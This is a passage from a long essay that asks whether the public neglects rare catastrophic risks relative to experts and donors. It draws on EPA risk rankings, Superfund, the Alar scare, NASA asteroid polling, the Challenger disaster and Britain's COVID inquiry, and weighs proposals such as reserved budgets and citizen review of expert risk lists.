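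| Problem | EPA staff, 1987 | Public's rank out of 15, 1984–86 | Science Advisory Board, 1990 | Public calling it "very serious", 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Medium to low risk | 1 | Not on its high-risk lists | 66% |
| Oil spills | Mixed, or medium to low | 5 | Low risk to ecosystems | 60% |
| Indoor air pollution | High risk to health | 10 | High risk to health | 22% |
| Climate change | High risk to ecosystems, low to health | 15 | High risk to ecosystems | 48% |
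| Ozone depletion | High to medium | Not on the list | High risk to ecosystems | 60% |

Public opinion reached the EPA mainly through Congress, which passed a separate law for each problem as voters became alarmed about it. In 1987 the agency spent several billion dollars on waste cleanup and several million on climate change and indoor air pollution, according to the journal Science. Existing laws and running costs fixed about 80% of the budget, and Reilly's aides thought they could redirect only about 5% in practice.

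Climate change and ozone depletion were already under way, so neither was a pure tail risk. But both could cause global damage that would be slow or impossible to reverse, which is partly why the board rated them so high. It argued that some dangers are so serious that society should act on incomplete evidence, treating the cost as "a kind of insurance premium". People make much the same argument for spending money on tail risks. In the mid-1980s the public ranked the greenhouse effect last, so on climate change the EPA's experience supports the crowding-out objection.

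Ozone depletion fits the objection less well, since it evidently did not have to top the public's list of dangers for governments to act on it. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible, and an EPA risk assessment supported the American negotiators. In early 1988, only 47% of Americans called ozone depletion very serious, well below the share for hazardous waste.

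The public also gave some rare disasters more priority than the experts did. Chemical plant accidents came third in the polls of 1984–86, while EPA staff rated accidental releases of toxic chemicals as a medium to low risk. A leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in December 1984. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) notes that radiation from nuclear accidents was among the public's top five health concerns but that the EPA's experts did not rank it. The experts may have left out this risk because another agency regulates reactors. Even so, the public worried more about these unlikely but potentially very harmful accidents than about everyday indoor air pollution.

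### How the public's list changed

Allen suggested that climate change came last because few people had heard of it, its effects lay far in the future and beyond ordinary experience, and it had no obvious culprit. He expected it to rise once people knew more. In EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991), Thomas Miller and Edward Keller of the polling company Roper reported such a rise, with the share of Americans who called the greenhouse effect very serious growing from 33% in 1988 to 48% in 1990, and the share for ozone depletion from 47% to 60%. In Britain, 44% were very worried about climate change and 56% about the ozone layer in May 1989.

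However, the public moved away from the experts on oil spills. The share of people calling spills very serious rose from 38% to 60% after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, although experts thought spills posed a fairly low risk. Miller and Keller concluded that some changes in opinion came more from media attention than from greater knowledge. The same could be true of the increase for climate change, in which case the public was right about it in 1990 partly because journalists happened to be covering it.

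Greater concern about one problem did not obviously reduce concern about the others. Of the 29 problems in the Roper surveys, 18 worried more people in 1990 than in 1988, though people rated each problem separately and so never had to choose among them. Researchers later found the same pattern in concern about COVID-19 and climate change.

The public's answers also depended on the name of the problem. In 1990, 51% rated "solid waste created by people's litter and trash" very serious, but only 31% did when Roper called it "non-hazardous waste sites such as trash from households and industry". The word "hazardous" probably raised concern and helped put hazardous waste first.

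The experts' list had gaps too. The EPA staff of 1987 defined problems to match the agency's existing laws and programmes, so they left out habitat destruction and species extinction, which the outside advisers later counted among the four highest risks to ecosystems. The health advisers questioned whether anyone had enough data to rank health risks accurately. Staff and the public both ranked genetic engineering low. They had in mind the release of altered organisms rather than engineered weapons, but a budget based on either list would have put little money towards what Ord now considers one of the largest existential risks.

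### Superfund and Alar

Congress created Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste sites, in 1980, after alarm over buried chemicals at Love Canal. Sunstein considers such programmes a predictable result of the availability heuristic. He argues that if people worry about abandoned dumps, a democratic government will probably spend heavily on them even when the risks are relatively small. His later essay on probability neglect gives the example of people living near a waste site who distrust officials' assurances that harm is extremely unlikely.

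Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, made a similar criticism in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). One of his examples was a case he had judged involving a waste site in New Hampshire. Companies had already cleaned up most of the site, and the dispute was over $9.3 million to clean up the rest. Without the extra work, children could have eaten small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The work would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played.

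Breyer's example shows wasteful spending at the end of a clean-up, but the early work may still have brought large benefits. The EPA staff had judged the risks that remained under existing controls, so a low ranking for hazardous waste did not mean that the country could safely stop controlling it. Similarly, a flood-prone town with good levees would rank floods low but would still need to maintain the levees. The newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News highlighted the agency's own caveat that its efforts might be what kept some risks low.

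The EPA staff also accepted that waste posed a very serious risk in some places, but they ranked it low nationally because relatively few people lived close enough to be affected. The public seems to have understood this. In the polls Allen cites, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health. Most people who wanted action were therefore not exaggerating the danger to themselves. They may have thought it unfair for a company to poison its neighbours' water, however many people it harmed.

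Joe Biden, then a senator, made this argument at Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994. He accepted that coal dust kills more people than nuclear power but said that Americans fear a reactor more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that they would change their values after seeing a cost-benefit analysis. Biden was defending a preference for preventing a rare disaster over steady deaths, which is the opposite of the preference that the crowding-out objection attributes to the public.

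Sunstein replies that many of the public's judgments rest on mistakes of fact, which can't be defended as differences in values. Both points can apply to the same programme, since someone may object to involuntary risks on principle and also greatly overestimate how many people a dump will harm. The Science Advisory Board took a middle position. It wanted the EPA to match its resources to risks, but also to involve the public broadly in ranking them, because people's views included considerations such as justice that a count of deaths leaves out. David Durenberger, a Republican senator, doubted that a single measure of risk could settle priorities. He thought that people enthusiastic about the new rankings had ignored the board's own cautions about missing data.

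The EPA's spending was badly matched to its experts' ranking, but that does not show that Superfund took money from climate change. Much of Superfund's money came from special taxes on the oil and chemical industries, and Congress would not necessarily have spent that money on a different danger. Science reported in 1990 that budgets for climate change and radon were rising while funding for hazardous waste stayed fairly steady.

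The scare over Alar was shorter, and public opinion took effect through shoppers rather than Congress. Growers sprayed Alar on apple trees to stop the fruit from dropping early. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* publicised an environmental group's estimate that Alar would cause cancer in about one in 4,200 young children exposed to it. Many parents stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food within months. Kuran and Sunstein consider this another availability cascade and think the estimate was much too high.

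The fear had some basis, however. The EPA estimated a lower risk than the campaigners did, but it also considered Alar a probable cause of cancer and had already announced plans to propose a ban. The experts and campaigners disagreed about the size of the risk and how quickly to act. Efforts to prevent tail risks did not obviously suffer. Apple growers bore much of the cost, and the decision to stop selling Alar used little public money that could have gone to preventing a catastrophe.

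### Voters who reward relief but not preparedness

Elections give politicians a reason to respond to disasters, but perhaps not to prevent them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared natural disasters, federal spending and US election returns between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Doubling relief before an election raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point on average.

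Specialists generally consider prevention better value than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. If that held for the next $100 million, the spending would prevent $1.5 billion in damage but win the president no votes. Spending the same sum on relief could win votes even though it would prevent none of that damage. The return on preparedness might well fall as spending grew, since governments would run out of the cheapest improvements, but it could fall a long way and the spending would still prevent more damage than it cost.

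Floods and storms happen often enough that a government can show within a decade or two that its precautions worked. If voters don't reward those precautions, politicians have even less reason to expect a reward for preventing a much rarer disaster.

But votes are an imperfect guide to what people want. A family knows the government helped when it receives a relief cheque, but it may never learn that a new drainage system kept its house dry. Voters could therefore value preparedness highly and still fail to reward it. In that case, the neglect comes from how elections work, and asking people directly about preparedness would reduce it.

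Later research gives some support to this interpretation. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found more support for preparedness than legislators usually assume. They argue that legislators could use this support to improve their chances of re-election. The finding makes Healy and Malhotra's description of voters as "myopic", or short-sighted, less certain. It is still consistent with the election results, because people can approve of a programme in a survey without voting for whoever funded it.

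Living with a danger does not seem to make people more willing to support public investment in preparing for it. People in fire-prone parts of northern California and on hurricane coasts are no more willing than other Americans. This is surprising, since homeowners buy more flood insurance after a flood. One possible reason is that people in these places mostly see the government help after a disaster, so they come to think of relief as the normal remedy. Insurance also protects the buyer's own house, while the benefits of public investment may go to someone else.

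### Asteroids and astronauts

Americans have expressed the opposite preference about space. In 2018 and 2023, the Pew Research Center asked them how much priority NASA should give to various goals. The 2018 survey had 2,541 participants (Axios, *By the numbers*, 2018), and the 2023 survey had 10,329 (Pew Research Center, 2023). The table shows the percentage who chose "top priority" for three of the goals, from Pew's detailed results.

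| Goal for NASA | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring asteroids and other objects that could hit the Earth | 62% | 60% |
| Monitoring key parts of the Earth's climate system | 63% | 50% |
| Sending astronauts to explore the Moon | 13% | 12% |

In 2023, only 11% of respondents called sending astronauts to Mars a top priority. Opposition varied as much as support. While 41% said that sending people to the Moon was not too important or that NASA should not do it, 9% said the same of monitoring asteroids. In an AP-NORC poll reported in VOA News' *Americans to NASA*, two-thirds considered monitoring asteroids and comets very or extremely important.

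Asteroids moved into first place only because the share of people who gave climate top priority fell by 13 points. The share for asteroids also fell slightly. This doesn't fit well with the suggestion in SpacePolicyOnline's *Pew Poll* (2023) that asteroids rose partly because of NASA's DART mission, which deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid in 2022. Since no asteroid had caused a major disaster in the meantime, the nearly stable share for asteroids suggests that support for watching them doesn't depend on a recent scare.

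The budget did not follow these preferences. In 2018 a return to the Moon was a White House priority but came last on the public's list. In 2023 NASA had more than $5.4 billion for its Moon programme, Artemis, and $138 million for detecting and monitoring asteroids, according to Universe Today, a ratio of about 39 to 1. Scientific American notes that NASA's priorities have often differed from the public's. Here officials and legislators favoured the visible project, and greater public control might have moved money towards a tail risk.

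A telescope costs far less than landing people on the Moon, so the size of the gap doesn't prove that NASA neglected asteroids. Asteroid detection could have had enough money at $138 million while Artemis was short at $5.4 billion. Pew let people name any number of goals as top priorities and didn't tell them what each would cost. It compared monitoring asteroids with space exploration rather than with hospitals or schools, so people could choose monitoring without giving up protection from an everyday harm.

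A 2026 survey suggests that enthusiasm for the Moon depends on how and when people are asked. Ipsos' *Americans express pride in U.S. space program* (2026) found that 69% considered a Moon landing important and 59% a Mars landing. Ipsos asked in the days before the Artemis II astronauts flew past the Moon, and it is much easier to call something "important" than a "top priority". Even then, more people (90%) considered it important for NASA to monitor climate, weather and natural disasters. Ipsos gave no separate figure for asteroids. Tomaswick (2026), in *How the American Public Really Feels About the Booming Space Economy*, describes a survey of 1,000 voters the following month as showing similar enthusiasm for space and a practical interest in what it can do for the Earth.

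A ranking confined to AI has a similar limit. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology decisions, worked with OpenAI to have about 1,000 Americans rank statements about making AI safe. The participants compared AI concerns only with other AI concerns, so the ranking could not show whether they would fund preventing an AI catastrophe ahead of healthcare.

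### Why some rare dangers did better than others

A disaster's probability does little to explain which of these dangers people favoured. A large asteroid impact is far less likely than a hurricane, yet people gave asteroids high priority and did not reward preparation for hurricanes. Asteroid impacts, reactor accidents and chemical explosions are all single, sudden events that people can easily picture. In the mid-1980s few people could picture what the greenhouse effect would do. By 1990 many more considered it serious, although it was still slow and had no single culprit, so publicity can partly make up for a danger being hard to picture.

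How people expressed their opinion mattered at least as much. When Pew asked specifically about asteroids, most respondents wanted NASA to watch for them. In an election, nobody reminds voters of the disasters that preparedness prevented. A tail risk therefore seems to get more support when organisers put it on a list than when voters must remember it.

Tail risks are also at a disadvantage because people feel less strongly about them. People near waste sites had a local grievance, a company to blame and a reason to keep pressing their representatives, much like those who voted against data centers in 2026. Few people have a comparable reason to lobby for asteroid detection. The poll in which a tail risk did best had little effect on the budget, while the fear of waste helped to create a programme costing billions. Even wide public support for reducing a tail risk can be too weak to change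 spending unless a formal procedure, such as a vote on the budget, gives it some force.

These cases can disprove the claim that the public always puts rare disasters last, but they can't show how often it does. All of them come from the United States, and several are well known because critics chose them to illustrate public error. They also differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate one cause. Asteroids, for example, are easier to picture than climate change, but also cheaper to monitor and less politically divisive. None of the cases involved a citizens' assembly or asked people to weigh human extinction against an everyday harm under a fixed budget. The EPA's experience comes closest to a test of whether spending follows public fears, but its experts were comparing pollutants, and almost nothing on their list could have ended humanity.

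## Would experts or donors neglect rare catastrophes less?

Public neglect of tail risks is a reason to limit the public's influence only if the people who would otherwise set the agenda neglect those risks less. The EPA's experts took climate change more seriously than the public did in the mid-1980s, which fits the crowding-out objection. But the people who would set the agenda include elected politicians and private donors as well as government scientists. These groups have different incentives, so a good record for one is weak evidence about the others.

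### Sunstein's case for insulated experts

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that the availability heuristic, probability neglect and discussion among like-minded people distort public judgments of risk. He proposed giving more decisions to expert agencies that voters and politicians can't easily pressure. The agencies would use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's expected benefits with its costs, usually in money. He thinks democratic governments should respond to people's values but need not respond to their factual mistakes.

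In an earlier essay of almost the same name, Sunstein contrasts "technocrats", who want regulators to follow the evidence, with "populists", who want them to follow what citizens fear. He sides mostly with the technocrats, though he accepts that science can't determine policy alone and that officials rely on the availability heuristic too.

Cost-benefit analysis is attractive for tail risks because it doesn't require anyone to remember a disaster. In the earlier invented example, harm B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people. A measure that cut this chance by 1% would save an expected 1,000 lives a year. If an agency valued each life at $10 million, the measure would be worth up to $10 billion a year, even if B never happened. But if the agency's analysts put the chance of B at 1 in 1,000,000, the same proportional cut would be worth only $10 million a year. For an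 unprecedented disaster, they have no historical record for judging which estimate is right.

Sunstein would go further for the largest disasters. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) quotes his comparison of three environmental problems with the same expected number of deaths.

| Chance of the harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 million | 200 |
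| 1 in 2 | 400 | 200 |
| Certain | 200 | 200 |

He would first address the problem that might kill 200 million Americans, because he thinks losing about two-thirds of the population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He worries that in practice this problem would often be addressed last.

Sunstein wants experts to correct neglect as well as panic. But he is defending public agencies, which have legal duties and work under an elected government. Private donors have neither constraint and need not use cost-benefit analysis, so his argument gives little support to letting them set the agenda.

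### The dispute over *Laws of Fear*

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) object that Sunstein left out culture. They argue that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society, and they call this cultural cognition. Someone who cares a lot about equality is more likely to believe that industry is dangerous, and an individualist is more likely to believe that guns are safe. If so, an agency that dismisses a public fear as a mistake may be taking sides in a dispute about values while appearing to settle a question of fact.

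Experts also disagree about risk along cultural lines, according to Kahan, a law professor at Yale and the review's lead author. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, a blog post about the review, Kahan (2005) accepts that scientists may know more about the size of a risk, but says they have "no special competence to say what vision of society" the law should express. Kahan and Braman report that even specialists in measuring the effects of policies disagree along these lines on issues such as gun control and the death penalty.

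Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition results from limited reasoning rather than being an alternative to it. "Misfearing" is his word for fearing what is safe and neglecting what is dangerous. Cultural groups differ partly through social influence. A person who can't check whether a chemical is dangerous will probably believe what friends and allies believe, and that belief can be false. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular views of risk as failures of reasoning.

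Sunstein is right that values don't change facts. A virus kills the same share of the people it infects whatever they think of the drug industry. His remedy is less certain to work, because it relies on careful reasoning to remove bias, and Kahan and colleagues later found that such reasoning can increase it. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), their experiment grew out of this dispute. They gave people a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers read it more accurately, whatever their politics. When it was about gun control, being good with numbers helped people much more if the correct answer suited their politics. Skill with numbers evidently isn't enough to prevent bias, but the participants were not specialists, and professional training may offer some protection.

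This matters more for some tail risks than for others. Few people have a political stake in asteroids, but American liberals are now 17 percentage points more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity. Kahan also offers an unexpected defence of Sunstein's proposal, arguing that the dry language of costs and benefits may keep a risk from becoming a contest between ways of life. Someone who wants steady funding for asteroid detection might therefore prefer that it never become a campaign issue.

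### Dread, control and the worst year

Slovic's work suggests that ordinary people may notice some tail risks more readily than experts do. For *Rating the Risks*, he and his colleagues asked experts, students and members of two civic groups to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings followed estimated yearly deaths so closely that they seemed to equate risk with yearly deaths. The public's ratings followed these estimates only moderately. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest, members of the other civic group ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it much lower.

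The public's answers about a disastrous year explain much of the gap. Almost 40% of respondents' answers implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in such a year, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in any year.

Respondents also rated each item on nine qualities, including whether people chose the risk, could control it and dreaded it. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and estimated deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

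An engineered pandemic would probably score high on most of the qualities that made nuclear power frightening. People who judge a danger by its worst year would take it seriously, but an official who ranked dangers by recorded deaths would count it as zero until it happened. An expert who calculated expected deaths would avoid that error but would need an estimate of how likely such a pandemic is.

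Slovic describes the public's way of judging risk as a "rival rationality". He argues in *Perception of risk* (1987) that well-intended policies may fail if officials don't understand how people think about danger. Sunstein thinks that Slovic's own evidence of the public's factual errors undermines that description. Both could be right about nuclear power, since it is reasonable to dislike a danger one can't control, but it may not be reasonable to expect 100,000 deaths.

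However, people may not put much money toward a tail risk just because they dread it. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies in which people chose between policies with equal expected deaths, such as losing 200 people for certain or taking a 1% chance of losing 20,000. They call preferring the certain loss "catastrophe aversion" and preferring the gamble "catastrophe acceptance". Of the 19 results in their summary, 13 show acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. One study compared the public with experts and found acceptance among the public and mixed results among the experts.

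Most of these choices involved fewer than 1,000 people, and the wording could reverse the answers. In a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% of participants preferred the gamble when Tversky and Kahneman described the outcomes as deaths, but 72% preferred the certain option when they described them as lives saved. People can also dread a disaster and still choose a gamble that will probably kill nobody. Dread could put a tail risk on the agenda, but people might still choose to save those who would otherwise certainly die.

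### When experts and officials neglected a danger

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that well-qualified people often forget a basic safety rule: the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the editors would have needed to be extremely confident to set the warnings aside, and that they lacked the expertise for such confidence. He doesn't claim the warnings were correct.

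He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at that probability, a disaster that killed all 8 billion people would have an expected toll of 800 deaths.

Under this rule, anyone can demand attention for a tiny probability by describing a large enough disaster, which is a well-known problem. Price replies that decision-makers should consider the expertise of those giving the warning, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. His reply helps them decide which dangers to examine, but not how to divide money among them. Price once directed a research centre on existential risk, so he has a professional interest in the subject. One editorial can show that well-qualified people sometimes dismiss a catastrophe too easily, but not whether they do so more or less often than the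 public.

Price's other main case concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that rubber seals could fail. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers recommended a delay, but changed their minds after NASA officials objected. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers were much closer, since NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Leaving a decision to experts may therefore mean that their managers make it.

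Britain's preparations for a pandemic failed in a different way. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the country's public inquiry into COVID-19, found that officials had prepared for the wrong pandemic. They had recognized the general danger, since pandemic influenza was the government's highest-ranked risk. A briefing for the health secretary gave it a 3% chance each year and a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths, which is an expected loss of up to 22,500 lives a year.

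The 2019 assessment's worst case for a new infectious disease other than influenza was 200 deaths. By the end of 2023, the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The 200-death figure was a planning scenario, not a forecast, but it implied that only influenza required pandemic plans.

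The health department had modelled this scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a related virus. A committee of experts advised that such an outbreak was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department kept using the scenario but did not keep the committee's warning with it. Successive risk assessments also referred to a national plan for SARS, but the government never gave the inquiry a copy, and Hallett doubts that the plan ever existed.

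Officials here made the same mistake as Kates's managers on the flood plain, who treated the last flood as the worst that could happen. Hallett blames "groupthink" among advisers, who had too little freedom to dissent and faced little challenge from outside. She also blames ministers for not questioning them enough. The case shows that a government with access to experts can still make the errors that the crowding-out objection attributes to voters, though it doesn't show that the British public would have asked for a coronavirus plan.

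### Specialists and their donors

People who study catastrophes full-time have a better record of noticing new ones than general officials do. Open Philanthropy had already spent heavily on AI risk by 2022, when Gaskell's participants ranked that risk near the bottom of their worries. If the public had controlled that money, it would probably have funded much less work on AI risk before ChatGPT appeared.

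Specialists can also correct people's tendency to focus on recent events. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that natural disasters are very unlikely to destroy humanity in the coming century, whereas nuclear weapons have already brought the world extremely close to catastrophe. An assembly that worried most about natural pandemics would benefit from hearing this argument. But specialists' early warnings can be wrong, and people remember specialists more easily when their concerns later spread.

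Private donors can fund work on a danger that no majority cares about and wait decades for results, but voters and legislatures can't correct their mistakes. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave about twice as much for AI as for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, which may or may not have been the right ratio. Researchers who depend on a few donors also have a reason to study what those donors consider important. The *Washington Post* article that used the phrase "a purely hypothetical risk" quotes critics who say that people worried about AI fixate on one kind of catastrophe and exclude many others. Price criticises the article's dismissive tone, but he too wants a research community that covers both immediate and long-term dangers.

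Donors may have commercial interests as well. Anthropic, which helped fund Public First, would have to follow the AI rules that the network campaigns for. It might sincerely want those rules for safety and still prefer a version that costs its competitors more. A donor without such interests may have unusual values, as longtermists do.

On this evidence, specialists with independent funding are probably better than the public at finding obscure tail risks. There is much less reason to think that officials are better in general, or that a few donors should decide how much society spends on each danger.

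### Telling a mistake from a value judgment

Evidence can reveal a factual mistake. Participants in a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, for example, believed that tornadoes killed far more Americans than lightning did. Anyone who wanted to spend more on tornadoes for that reason should reconsider after seeing the figures. But someone who knows the figures and would still rather prevent deaths that happen together than deaths that happen separately is making a value judgment, on which a statistician has no more authority than anyone else.

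Organisers can partly separate factual mistakes from differences in values by giving people the relevant facts and asking again. The study of Parfit's question did this with a reminder about the long term. Half of the Britons who received it still disagreed with Parfit, so experts would need an ethical argument to overrule them.

The test is imperfect because people may reject accurate information that threatens their group's outlook, as in the gun-control experiment, and so keep a mistaken answer.

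Many disputes about existential risk fit neither category neatly, because experts disagree about the facts. Suppose one group puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. Choosing which estimate to act on requires a judgment about which error would be worse. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. These priorities are value judgments rather than findings from data. The public has a good claim to help decide how many false alarms about catastrophes to accept, since it would pay for the precautions and suffer the disaster.

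### Letting the public set the acceptable risk

Citizens could decide what they value and how much risk they will accept, while experts estimate the probabilities. The assemblies Cremer and Kemp propose could do the citizens' part. This arrangement separates questions of value from questions of fact, but there is little evidence that it would work for tail risks.

People's stated limits on risk are unstable. In research by Coleman and colleagues, the threshold for making extinction the top priority roughly halved when people first thought about a single city. An assembly would probably produce more considered answers, though the order of its sessions might still influence them. A limit also means little unless people consider what they would give up to meet it, because almost everyone would choose zero risk if it required no sacrifice.

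The *Challenger* disaster shows how even a strict limit on acceptable risk can fail. NASA's target did not protect the crew, because managers could proceed as though the shuttle met it while their own engineers thought it did not. If citizens set a limit for an AI system or a virus laboratory, its developers would have the same incentive to find an expert with a low estimate. The organisers would need independent estimators and a rule, chosen in advance, for handling disagreements between them.

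### Reserving part of the budget

A government could instead set aside a fixed share of its risk budget for rare catastrophes and let the public influence how it spends the rest. At least on paper, it couldn't spend the reserved money on everyday harms. Citizens might well accept a small share, since Americans in Coleman and colleagues' study wanted far more spending on extinction risks but ranked them below healthcare.

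The US Congress set aside $5.593 billion in advance, for fiscal years 2004 to 2013, to buy medical defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011). The government committed about $2 billion of it to products against anthrax, botulism, radiation and smallpox. Congress could easily have postponed these purchases if they had been part of an ordinary yearly budget.

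But later Congresses had taken back $1.461 billion, or 26%, by fiscal year 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service. The president's budget for 2012 proposed transferring another $765 million. Some of the transferred money went to pandemic influenza and to developing other defences against the same threats, so work on tail risks kept some of it. The rest of the fund survived for eight years, but there is no similar programme funded year by year to compare it with, so nobody can tell how much the advance commitment helped.

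A reserve also gives agencies a reason to describe their usual work as addressing "catastrophic risks". A list of eligible threats would limit this, but it could leave out a new danger, as Britain's planners did. A fixed share can also be too small or too large. If the best available projects cost $300 million and the reserve is $500 million, officials may spend the remaining $200 million on poor ones unless they can save it for later.

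### Letting the public review an expert list

Experts could also draw up a list of dangers, with their estimates and reasons, and ask citizens to question it, reorder it and suggest additions. Citizens would then consider obscure risks they would never have named themselves, and the experts would have to defend their omissions.

Britain's experience supports the need for some outside review. The government had published a simplified version of its risk assessments since 2008 but kept the full versions secret, and it did not commission an external review until January 2021, a year into the pandemic. It used parts of that review, by the Royal Academy of Engineering, in its next assessment. The reviewers were also experts, so this is evidence for outside criticism rather than for review by ordinary citizens.

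More than 20,000 responses to a public consultation on the inquiry's draft terms of reference led Hallett to recommend significant changes, including explicit attention to people's experiences and to the pandemic's unequal effects. The government accepted them all. The changes added matters that the officials' draft had not covered adequately, and the inquiry still examined preparation for future pandemics. However, the respondents chose to take part soon after a disaster, and they were widening an investigation rather than dividing a budget.

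A citizens' review could easily become a formality if experts decide which changes to accept. If citizens have the final say, they might move every unfamiliar danger to the bottom of the list. They could also miss the same things as the experts, as happened when the EPA's staff and the public both ranked genetic engineering low. Engineered viruses are also harder to review openly, because a detailed explanation of how one might kill millions could help someone make it. Organisers could give citizens the estimated probability and death toll without that explanation, but they would then have to take the most important part of the experts' reasoning on trust.
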